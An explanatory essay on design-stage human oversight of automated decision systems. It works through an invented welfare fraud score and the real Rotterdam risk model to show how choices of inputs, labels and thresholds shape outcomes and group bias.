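# Human oversight of automated decision systems at the design stage

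## How automated decision systems use information about people

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. Welfare offices use such systems to choose which claims to investigate, hospitals to find patients who need extra care, employers to draw up interview lists, and banks to approve or refuse loans. Some consist of a few lines of arithmetic. Others use a statistical model fitted to many thousands of past cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, counts both kinds as automated decision systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One of its examples is Poland's public employment service, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories by facts such as age, education and work history. The category determined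 how much support a person could get.

Automated decision systems work on inputs, which are pieces of information about a person or case. Much of what a system does to people depends on choices its makers make before it runs, including which inputs to use. Most discussion of human oversight concerns people who monitor a running system and correct its mistakes, but people can also examine these earlier choices before the system affects anyone, provided they understand how it uses inputs to make decisions.

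### From a purpose to a flag

A hypothetical city benefits office pays 40,000 people and has enough investigators to check a few hundred of them a month. Its figures and scoring rule are also invented, but real systems follow much the same steps.

Someone has to set the purpose of an automated decision system. An office director may want to find fraud, but could use the same staff and files to find people whom the office underpays. In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan raise the prior question of whether an organisation can fairly use such a system for its chosen purpose at all. They distinguish this from how the system treats one group relative to another.

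The office then needs a label, which is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. No office has a record of which cases were truly fraud, so this one uses the results of old investigations instead. Its label is "investigation found an error", which applies whether someone forged a payslip or forgot to submit one.

The inputs come from records the office already stores, such as an appointment log, a list of past addresses or a tax registration. An analyst converts these records into features, which are inputs in a form the model can use. A list of addresses with dates becomes "moved in the past year: yes or no", and the appointment log becomes a count of missed appointments. Each conversion loses information. A member of staff who reads "missed appointments: 1" cannot tell whether the claimant stayed in bed or was in hospital. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*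 (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists information about what the features mean among the things that help an overseer do the job.

Now the analyst writes the scoring rule:

score = 2 × (missed appointments) + 3 × (moved in the past year) + 1 × (self-employed)

The last two features equal 1 for yes and 0 for no. The office also sets the threshold at which the system flags a person for investigation. The office picks 5 because that yields about as many flags as the investigators can handle.

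A self-employed hairdresser who moved flat in the spring and missed one appointment would score 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the system would flag her and an investigator would ask for her bank statements. If the analyst had left out the address feature, she would score 3 and the system would not flag her. Her conduct, the threshold and the investigator are the same in both versions, so the choice of inputs decides her case before any official sees it.

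The full set of scores, with flags in bold, looks like this:

| Missed appointments | Neither moved nor self-employed | Self-employed only | Moved only | Moved and self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | **5** | **6** |
| 2 | 4 | **5** | **7** | **8** |
| 3 | **6** | **7** | **9** | **10** |

Claimants who have moved get a flag after one missed appointment. Those who haven't moved get one after two missed appointments if they are self-employed, and after three if they are not. Self-employment therefore changes the outcome only for people who haven't moved and have missed exactly two appointments. The analyst who chose the numbers 2, 3 and 1 may well not have noticed these effects, because even with three features it takes a table to see them. The threshold matters just as much. If it were 4, the office would also investigate self-employed people who have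 moved but never missed an appointment.

The investigator receives a name and perhaps a number. The EDPS points out that the output an official sees often reflects intermediate steps the system has already carried out, including an evaluation of which data are relevant. An attentive investigator may still drop the hairdresser's case, though people often go along with what a system suggests. In the version without the address feature, the system does not flag her file, so no investigator would review it even if her claim contained an error.

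### Rules that people write and models that learn

The benefit score is a hand-written rule for which a person chose the features and the points. A 2025 summary of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's chapter *When is Automated Decision Making Legitimate?*, with the same title, distinguishes three forms of automation, any of which the benefits office could have used. In the first, programmers write software to apply rules that people have already made through an ordinary policy process, and machine learning plays no direct part. In the second, machine learning imitates people's informal judgement, as when software grades essays the way a teacher would. The office could train a model on which files its experienced investigators chose to open, and the model would reproduce their hunches. In the third, the computer derives a new decision rule from data. The office would train a model on what past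 investigations found and let the computer work out the points.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 closed investigations. Of the 200 people who had moved in the past year, 60 (30 per cent) had an error in their claim, compared with 80 (10 per cent) of the 800 who had not. Logistic regression, a common method for calculating a model's weights from such records, uses odds, the number of cases with an error divided by the number without. The odds are 60/140, or 0.43, for people who had moved and 80/720, or 0.11, for the rest. The first figure is about 3.9 times the second. If the model has no other feature, the weight on "moved in the past year" is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.35. With several features, the computer searches for the combination of weights that makes the recorded outcomes most probable.

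The computer calculates the weight for moving house from the archive, so nobody has to believe that moving is suspicious. The archive covers only people whom somebody once decided to investigate. With the hand-written rule, a sceptical colleague can ask the analyst why moving counts for three points, and the analyst is responsible for answering, even if the answer is poor. With the learned rule, the analyst can show how the computer arrived at 1.35 without knowing why people who moved had more errors. They may lie more, or the office's own forms may handle a change of address badly.

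Logistic regression gives each feature one weight that people can read. Other learned models combine hundreds of features, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of many others, and there is no fixed list of points for each feature. People still choose the purpose, the label, the candidate features and the threshold for these models.

### Proxies for protected characteristics

The law in many countries restricts unequal treatment based on certain traits, such as sex or ethnic origin, which lawyers call protected characteristics. The benefit score has no field for any of these traits, but it can still treat groups differently. Suppose that 40 per cent of claimants from one ethnic minority moved in the past year, because they tend to rent on short leases, and that only 10 per cent of other claimants did. The address feature then adds an average of 1.2 points to the minority's scores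 (3 × 0.4) and 0.3 points to everyone else's (3 × 0.1). In this city the address feature is a proxy, which means it carries information about something else, here ethnicity, because the two correlate.

A proxy can also be a useful predictor, which makes it hard for people to agree on what to do about it. The 30 per cent and 10 per cent in the archive might reflect a real difference in how often claims go wrong. If so, removing the feature would make the office's predictions somewhat less accurate, while keeping it would send investigators disproportionately to one minority, and the office cannot choose between these outcomes by calculation alone.

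Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draw on information that appears in no list of features. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an invented software agent that services loans. The agent has no field for gender, but it has each customer's name and address, and while wording a payment reminder it infers that a customer is probably a woman. To show how an auditor could catch the consequences, they generated a log of 6,000 artificial accounts. At equal risk of default, the agent proposed adverse action, such as a frozen account, 6 percentage points more often for customers it classified as women. They had planted that disparity, so the exercise demonstrates an audit method and does not estimate how real lending agents behave. The agent misclassified the customer's gender in 902 accounts, and 314 of those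 drew adverse action. Some of them would be men harmed by a bias against women, and an audit that compared outcomes only by customers' true sex would miss that harm.

### Design time, run-time and inspection time

People can intervene in a system at design time, run-time or inspection time (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*). At design time, the benefits office can remove the address feature for every claimant at once. At run-time, an investigator can review the hairdresser's file and close it, but the next person who moves and misses an appointment will get the same flag. At inspection time, an auditor can review a year of flags, find that most of the people who had moved had done nothing wrong, and have the rule changed for the following year, but the office will already have investigated those people.

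The EDPS considers run-time oversight potentially the most consequential of these, since a person can still step in before an output takes effect. This argument is fair for a single wrong flag, but weaker when the rule itself is faulty, because the investigator then has to catch the same fault in every file.

People in other settings also inspect automated systems' output after the fact. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who each reviewed at least five student conversations with an AI learning assistant per week. The tutors' comments could shape the assistant's future answers but came too late for the conversations under review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a similar arrangement as systemic oversight, in which developers watch a system over many cases and then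 recalibrate, redesign or retrain it.

The three times form a cycle, and different organisations can be at different points in it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) borrows two roles from EU law. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. If the benefits office had bought its score from a software company, the company's design time would end on delivery. The office's design time would then begin, because it would still have to set a threshold and perhaps switch off some features. It could make those choices again after its first audit.

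A second set of terms, "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop", describes where a person stands in relation to the system. A person in the loop must act before any decision can be made, as when the office opens no investigation until a caseworker signs. A person on the loop monitors a system that decides by default, and can stop or change its actions. For example, investigations may open automatically unless a caseworker cancels them within five days. A person over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall results, like a director who chooses the threshold and reads the monthly totals.

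The first two descriptions follow Baum and Laux, who compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The third follows Darapaneni and colleagues. Other sources use the terms loosely. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, uses both "over" and "on" for a supervisor who can take control or adjust settings while the system runs, like a driver who changes a route planned by a navigation system. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary of EU guidelines from 2019 by the law firm Kramer Levin, uses "on the loop" to cover the design cycle as well. An organisation that promises "a human on the loop" may therefore mean a caseworker with a cancel button or somebody who helped choose the features. It is safer to ask what happens if that person does nothing, and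 whether they could have removed the address feature.

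## What oversight at the design stage means, and why checking outputs is not enough

Governments that regulate automated decision systems usually ask for output review, in which a person checks individual scores, recommendations or decisions while the system is in use. Design-stage oversight means that people examine the system's purpose, label, inputs, threshold and test results while it is being designed, and can change the design or stop the project.

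### What governments ask of reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child protection. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. The survey therefore covers output review, and its findings do not automatically apply to people who examine a design.

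Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which, with some exceptions, gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions when the effects on them are serious. These rules don't cover systems in which an official signs the final decision, as is normal in courts and child protection. An agency can also avoid these rules by adding an official who approves everything. Many of these laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but claimants have to know about that right and use it, and a benefit may have stopped for months before anyone reviews the decision.

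Fourteen documents stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores calls about possible child neglect, tells the public that supervisors have full discretion over which calls to pursue. The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input, so that officials don't approve files without reading them. None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three elements in them. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to disagree, should understand how the algorithm works, and should weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the score.

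### How well reviewers do the job

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, even when it is wrong. It can cause errors of omission, as when an investigator ignores a suspicious claim because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, as when the system flags a claim and the investigator pursues the claimant even though the papers are plainly in order.

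Experts make these errors too. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Officials may also accept a system's recommendation to protect themselves, since they would have to answer for overriding one that later proved correct.

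Some reviewers override the system often, and do so badly. Studies that Green reviews found that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants whom the system had recommended releasing. The judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police officers in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

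Training and explanations have helped less than people hoped. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and in some experiments, explaining the algorithm's advice made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Asking reviewers to write down their own view before they see the algorithm's has worked better. Part of the difficulty may be inherent in the job, because an agency buys a system that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to spot the system's bad predictions.

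Some evidence suggests that checking outputs can help. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County that found staff overriding many erroneous scores, and Sterz and colleagues cite the same work against the view that oversight is hopeless. They also describe a method in which the system offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one, and a person chooses from it. This made decisions more accurate on certain tasks. Green's evidence is from before 2022, but Gaube and colleagues draw on studies from 2024 and 2025 when they warn that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs, fail to intervene effectively and introduce biases of their own. Reviewers clearly catch some errors, but an agency has no grounds to assume that they catch most of them unless it has tested its own reviewers on its own system.

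Green argues that policies built on this assumption do harm because they make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges passing sentence may consider COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court knew of the concerns about errors and bias and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence in the case before it, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because judges have no use for a score that may not alter a sentence, and the concerns about error remain if it does.

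Output review also affects who takes the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the department's leaders had chosen the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green goes further and argues that even flawless reviewers would lend legitimacy to systems that should not exist. This argument is convincing for systems with an objectionable purpose, such as mass surveillance, but less so when the only objection to a system is that it makes mistakes, because flawless reviewers would correct them.

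### What a perfect reviewer would miss

Suppose the benefits office has reviewers with none of these weaknesses. It pays two groups of 1,000 people, and 50 people in each group have an error in their claim. The system flags 100 people in the first group and 200 in the second, regardless of who has an error. Since 5 per cent of each group have an error, about 5 per cent of those flagged in each group will have one too.

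| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with an error | 50 | 50 |
| People flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, with an error | 5 | 10 |
| Flagged, without an error | 95 | 190 |
| People with an error whom the system does not flag | 45 | 40 |

The reviewers investigate everyone in both piles and reach the right answer every time. They find errors in 5 per cent of each pile, so nothing looks odd. But they have investigated 190 innocent people in the second group and 95 in the first. That is 20 per cent of the people in the second group whose claims were correct, compared with 10 per cent in the first. The reviewers cleared all of these people, but each person first had to hand over their bank statements and wait for an answer.

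Checking individual files, however carefully, would not reveal this. Someone has to count the flags in each group and divide by the number of people in that group, including those who were never flagged. Gaube and colleagues likewise assign fairness between groups to overseers who study many decisions over days or weeks, not to those who check single outputs. The office could calculate these rates after a year of investigations, or it could run the proposed rule on last year's records before launch and get the figures without investigating anyone.

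The reviewers would also fail to notice that the system is useless. The office could find errors in 5 per cent of cases by choosing people at random, but the reviewers see only flagged files, so they don't know how common errors are among everyone else. To find out, the office would have to check a random sample of unflagged people. Reviewers would never see the files of 85 of the 100 people with errors.

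These numbers are deliberately extreme. Most real systems do better than chance, and two groups rarely have the same rate of error. When the rates differ, some gap in how often people are flagged may be justified, but counting alone is not enough to determine how much.

### How discretion moves to the designers

The law gives caseworkers, police officers and judges some discretion in applying general policies to particular people. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a move from "street-level" to "system-level" bureaucracy. As software takes over routine decisions, the people who design it make choices that used to belong to officials at the counter. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* compares legal systems including those of Italy, Germany, Estonia and China, and similarly concludes that public bodies increasingly exercise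 their discretion in advance, through the design of the algorithm, which raises questions about legitimacy and democratic control.

Before the benefits office had a score, an investigator who noticed a missed appointment could ask the claimant about it, and investigators might disagree about whether a hospital stay was an acceptable excuse. Now the analyst has decided that every missed appointment counts for two points, whatever the reason, for all 40,000 claimants. This is a decision about how the city treats sick people, though the analyst may think of it as a technical setting.

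Administrative law mostly protects people one decision at a time. A claimant can ask for reasons, respond to them and appeal. If the reason is that she scored 6 and the threshold is 5, an appeal body can confirm the arithmetic without changing the rule that adds three points for moving house. Ferrari Zumbini reports that some legal systems are extending responsibility to choices made at the design stage. Estonia, for instance, holds authorities responsible for the parameters they give a system. Ferrari Zumbini compares a public body's responsibility for its algorithm to a manufacturer's responsibility for its product.

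Moving discretion from officials at the counter to a scoring rule also has advantages. Officials can be prejudiced or inconsistent, and this is hard to detect when hundreds of them each use their discretion slightly differently. A scoring rule is in one place, where critics can read and test it. A city that publishes its rule and lets someone change it may gain more control over its officials' choices. But if nobody outside the project reads the rule, the city has replaced many small discretionary decisions with one large one that nobody checks.

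### Four conditions for effective oversight, applied to a design

A committee to review designs is easy to set up but may achieve nothing. We can judge whether it is effective by using the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for overseeing a system effectively, which are causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. They had in mind people who supervise a system and can intervene in it, and they treat engineering decisions as a separate task. But they also say the conditions fit many other roles in making and using AI. Some of the conditions need adapting for the design stage.

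**Causal power** at the design stage is the power to strike out an input, change the label or threshold, demand another test, or end the project. It is the equivalent of a working stop button on a factory robot. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button or actions that managers ignore by default. A real power can become a pseudo-option if it comes too late. A committee with a formal veto will find it very hard to use if the office has already paid for the software, trained its investigators and announced a launch date.

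**Epistemic access.** Overseers need to know what the risks are and which action would reduce them. A list of features is not enough. For "missed appointments", the committee would need to know where the count comes from, whether it includes appointments the office itself cancelled, and how many people would gain or lose a flag if the feature were removed. It would also need test results for different groups at the proposed threshold. Sterz and colleagues include knowledge of social and cultural matters where a risk cannot be assessed without it, though they do not demand perfect knowledge. Somebody taking part should know why claimants miss appointments, and that person may well be a welfare adviser or a former claimant.

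**Self-control.** Sterz and colleagues define this as overseers' ability to decide on any course of action open to them and follow it through. Their examples of people who lack it are someone severely short of sleep and someone whose job is so dull that their mind wanders. Few design committees have those problems. Their members are more likely to receive a long technical file the day before the meeting, or to work for the director whose project they are judging. At this stage, self-control therefore mainly requires enough time to review the design and enough independence to report a fault without fear of the consequences.

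Overseers must also have **fitting intentions**, meaning that they want to reduce the risks. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must choose the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the selection software, two duties that may conflict. A project leader who must deliver the benefit score on time is in the same position. The committee therefore needs an explicit duty to protect the people the system will affect, and at least some members with no stake in the launch. Overseers may also stop overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. A committee that must give written reasons for an objection but can approve a design with a signature has the same incentive not to object, which the office could remove by requiring reasons for both.

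If a committee can see the benefit score's full list of features but cannot change it, its members fail the first condition. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they are mere observers, even if they are alert, independent, devoted to claimants' interests and aware that the address feature will harm people with short leases most. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had an external advisory group of this kind, with no power to alter how the regulator applied its grading algorithm.

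According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Committee members without causal power are not responsible in that sense, though the office can still point to their names when something goes wrong.

A small change in the rules could give this committee indirect causal power. Sterz and colleagues accept that such power can be enough, since someone who oversees a university admissions tool may need only the ability to disregard its output and report problems to the provider. If the city had to publish the committee's objections before the council voted on the system, the members would have some influence over the result without being able to edit the feature list. How much they had would depend on whether councillors ever voted a system down.

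### The case for watching the running system

Some disagree that the design stage deserves this much attention. The EDPS puts run-time oversight first. Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for people who are prepared to monitor a running system and able to intervene in it.

This disagreement is partly about words. Baum and Laux allow for an "anticipatory" form of control, in which a person sets limits before a system operates and revises them after seeing how it behaves, and they do not argue that design is unimportant. This control differs from ordinary design mainly because the person can revisit the choice. The benefits office's threshold could qualify if the director reconsiders it every year, but a software company's choice of label would not, because it is fixed permanently when the company delivers the product. This distinction works for classifying roles,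 but it excludes from "oversight" the decisions that are hardest to undo, which are the ones that most need someone else to review them beforehand.

There is also a substantive disagreement, on which defenders of output review have a strong point. A design can only take account of what its makers thought to record. The benefit score cannot show that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital, and no committee could list every such circumstance in advance. The EDPS cites income records that conflict with a claimant's declaration and hardship that no document shows, and it wants welfare systems to refer such cases to a person. German law has a similar safeguard. Ferrari Zumbini explains that when someone submits facts an automated procedure cannot assess, the authority must consider them separately.

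People may also want a human decision-maker for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, examines what the law expects from the people who make legal decisions. Their discretion brings proportion and common sense to general rules and prevents gross miscarriages of justice, and meeting them lets people feel heard. Koulu also discusses the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's argument that slow and apparently wasteful steps in a court procedure may give judges time to think. A designer who removes those steps to save time could also remove the judgement. Koulu does not trust human oversight as such, and warns that without attention to its limits it could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation and protects nobody.

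Systems also change once they are running. If the benefits office stopped sending text reminders, missed appointments would rise, and a threshold that once produced a few hundred flags a month might produce thousands. A design committee that approved the score using last year's records could not have foreseen this, so the office would need someone to watch the monthly totals.

So the EDPS is right about harms that arise from one person's circumstances. But a fault in the rule itself, as the two piles show, may not be visible in any single file. The ranking also leaves out how much output review depends on earlier decisions. Before launch, somebody decides how many minutes an investigator gets for each case, what the screen shows, and whether closing a flagged file requires a supervisor's approval. An investigator with four minutes and only a score will not learn about the hospital stay. A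 design committee that ignored these arrangements would approve a safeguard without knowing whether it works.

### Putting the burden on the institution

Green proposes replacing the general faith in reviewers with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. Both come before an agency may use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage the agency writes a justification. It has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", meaning a purpose for which no government should use algorithms. Green's candidates for a ban include facial recognition by the police. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, on whether the agency can validly measure the outcome it wants to predict, and on access to the source code and training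 data. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can handle most of the decision-making. In the mixed cases people should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps them.

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together also needs evidence that they can. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the system. After launch, the agency should track how often staff override the algorithm and whether their overrides differ by race. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

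The second stage is public approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 surveillance technology ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A department must send the city council a report on the proposed uses and impacts, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. For state and federal agencies he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments from the public and explains how the final version responds to them.

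This is effective oversight at the design stage, because a council can reject a system. This kind of oversight is better suited to deciding whether to adopt a system than to choosing particular inputs. A council might approve the benefit score as a whole without anyone asking about the three points for moving house, unless the report had to justify each feature.

The proposal also has drawbacks. Leaving decisions to people by default can do harm, because human officials make errors and discriminate too. Green himself cites research in which algorithms made some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants. If approval takes two years, the people whom the old procedure treats badly have to wait. Self-interest is also a problem, since the agency that wants the system writes the case for it. Public review is supposed to correct for this, but Green concedes that nobody has yet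 worked out how to secure robust public participation in such decisions.

Johann Laux, who wrote the 2026 taxonomy with Baum, proposes "institutionalised distrust" of the people who oversee AI, because they may lack the skill for the job or have the wrong incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory, particularly the work of the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may misbehave. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all rest on that assumption.

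He derives six principles from this. Overseers should justify a system and their own role in writing, serve for limited periods, decide in groups, and work in institutions with limited powers that can check one another. People harmed by a system should be able to complain or go to court, and the public should be able to see how the oversight works. For the benefit score, this might mean an outside auditor whom the city replaces every few years, so that the auditor has less reason to please the software company to win repeat business.

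Some of the principles conflict, as Laux acknowledges. An auditor who leaves after three years takes their knowledge of the system with them. Groups can correct an individual's mistake or amplify it. When Gaube and colleagues mapped out oversight for a hiring system, they found a related risk that, with two people formally in charge, neither would feel responsible.

Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but sees a limit to it. Most people can agree that fewer deaths and injuries make a system safer, but it is much harder to agree on what would prove that overseers have protected people's rights well enough. A thorough written report can make a contested choice look settled. In the example of the two piles, the office investigates 19 innocent people for every error it finds. Tests before launch could give the council that figure, but the council would still have to decide how many innocent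 people it is willing to investigate to find one error.

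## Systems that treated personal characteristics as signs of risk

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a score much like the invented benefit score, but with 315 features instead of three, to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Rotterdam's score is unusually well documented because the city eventually gave journalists the model itself. Similar systems elsewhere in the Netherlands, and in Britain and France, also treated facts about people's lives as grounds for suspicion, some of them with only a handful of inputs. In each case somebody had written down the inputs before the system affected anyone, so we can ask who had read the list and what a careful reader could have learned from it.

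### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. The consulting firm Accenture built the city's risk model, and the city took over its development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, later obtained the list of inputs, which included age, sex, neighbourhood and marital status. About 20 inputs concerned language, such as whether a person had met the legal requirement to learn Dutch. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article from Lighthouse's joint investigation with the magazine WIRED, mentions more unusual ones, including the length of someone's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports.

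Fifty-four of the inputs recorded caseworkers' judgements, including remarks on a person's appearance. The city's software converted any general comment by a caseworker to a 1 and an empty comment field to a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect on a score as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes fed a fraud model. Another field held a code for each person's language, which was 0 for half the people in the data. When the journalists asked what 0 meant, the city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city did not know.

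The model learned from the files of 12,707 people whom Rotterdam had already investigated. Each file was labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "yes fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The model was a gradient boosting machine, a series of 500 decision trees in which each tree corrected errors left by the trees before it. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's record, such as whether the person was a woman, and each result determined the next test until the record reached an end point with a number attached. The software combined the numbers from all the trees into a score between 0 and 1. Because men and women could go down different branches, being a man might raise one person's score and lower another's.

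Officials ranked everyone by score and treated the top tenth as candidates for investigation. In an average year they investigated about 1,000 of them. In its own evaluation, the city found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. When Rotterdam picked people at random, about 21 per cent had broken some rule. If the city measured accuracy by successful investigations, the model would have raised that to about 32 per cent, and most of the people it selected would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the improvement was small for a model that used 315 facts about each person's life.

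City staff had the means to notice that the model treated groups differently. Its code included a script to check whether the top tenth contained too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The data scientists' handbook did not mention the script, and the city never ran it. De Rotte says that staff ran similar tests and found that some groups were over-represented. The city changed its selection of variables four times, but it kept using the model, and the investigations continued.

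In April 2021, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that the city did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. The auditors could not trace which ethical choices the fraud model's makers had made. They warned that low literacy could serve as a proxy and lead to biased results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. Four days after publication, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group, asked the council to halt the profiling until it was clear whether such methods could be lawful. The city accepted all the auditors' recommendations and suspended the model later that year, although the responsible alderman, Richard Moti, insisted in 2021 that there was "no bias in both the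 input and output".

In 2021 the model selected Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61. According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), she had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. Investigators took more than five months to close the case and found nothing wrong. When she later entered her details into the journalists' reconstruction of the model, the score rose from 0.3483, for an average person, to 0.643. Changing the sex from male to female took the score above 0.5, and adding her divorce and an adult son who does not live with her raised it further.

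Many harsh investigations had nothing to do with the score. The city investigated up to 6,000 people a year, and the model selected at most a third of them. Officials chose others by theme, such as single men in a certain neighbourhood. One man, whom the journalists call Oran, was selected in a batch of single men in 2018 and spent three years in court before he cleared his name and got €6,000 back. Better model features would not have helped him, because the same reporting rules and penalties for mistakes applied however the city picked people.

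### Scoring the same people twice

Lighthouse asked dozens of public bodies for their models, and only Rotterdam handed over everything needed to run one. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the chart file turned out to contain the records themselves, without names. The journalists could therefore run the model on real cases.

They compared groups in two ways. First, they scored people as they were and looked at who landed in the top tenth. This shows how a group fares but not why, since women might score higher because the women in the data were younger. Second, they made two copies of the dataset, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, changed nothing else, and scored both. Any difference in scores comes from that one input. Lighthouse did this for all 315 variables.

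| Trait | People scored as they were | Same people scored twice, with only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Has not met the Dutch language requirement | Almost 2 times as likely to be in the top tenth | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Is a parent | Over-represented in the top tenth by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Is a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

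Having a child in itself made only a small difference to a person's score. Parents scored high mostly because of things that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The model also raised women's scores because they were women, but other differences between the sexes partly cancelled this out. An official who compared only the average scores of men and women would have underestimated the effect of being a woman by about half.

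Some effects became large only in combination. When Lighthouse changed all the variables on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to land in the top tenth of risk scores as the same people with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to land there as a single Dutch man. Age mattered more than any other variable, and young people scored highest, although the dataset contained only 52 people under 27. A representative one would have contained about 880.

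None of this proves that the model was wrong about any group. To find out, the journalists needed the results of the old investigations, which the city withheld on privacy grounds. Without them, the journalists could not compare how often the model wrongly flagged women and men, or check whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often. Even those results would have been hard to interpret, because a group can have more recorded fraud simply from being investigated more often.

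The data also came from people the city had already chosen to investigate. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in the random checks. Their scores were higher than those of welfare recipients generally, so the exact ratios might differ in the full population. Changing one trait at a time can also produce combinations that are rare in real life, such as someone over 60 with a small child. Lighthouse repeated its tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results. It tested only the version in use in 2020 and 2021, though about 70 per cent of the variables matched those of the first version. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had suggested the same.

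### What a reader of Rotterdam's list could have seen

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that civil servants who knew the history of Dutch welfare policy could have seen reason to doubt the model from its list of inputs, before the city scored anyone. The list comes from a letter of August 2021, in which Moti gave all 315 inputs and their relative importance. It includes the age at which a woman had her first child, her number of children, the length of her relationship and several measures of her Dutch. Together, the inputs describe a migrant woman who became a mother young and has more children than average. The paper connects this profile to a long-standing view among Dutch officials and politicians that single mothers and migrants were likely to misuse benefits.

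They also found that the list left out how much welfare a person received and whether the person met the legal conditions for it. It contained hardly anything about conduct apart from missed appointments. Several inputs recorded good reasons for not working, such as a medical exemption.

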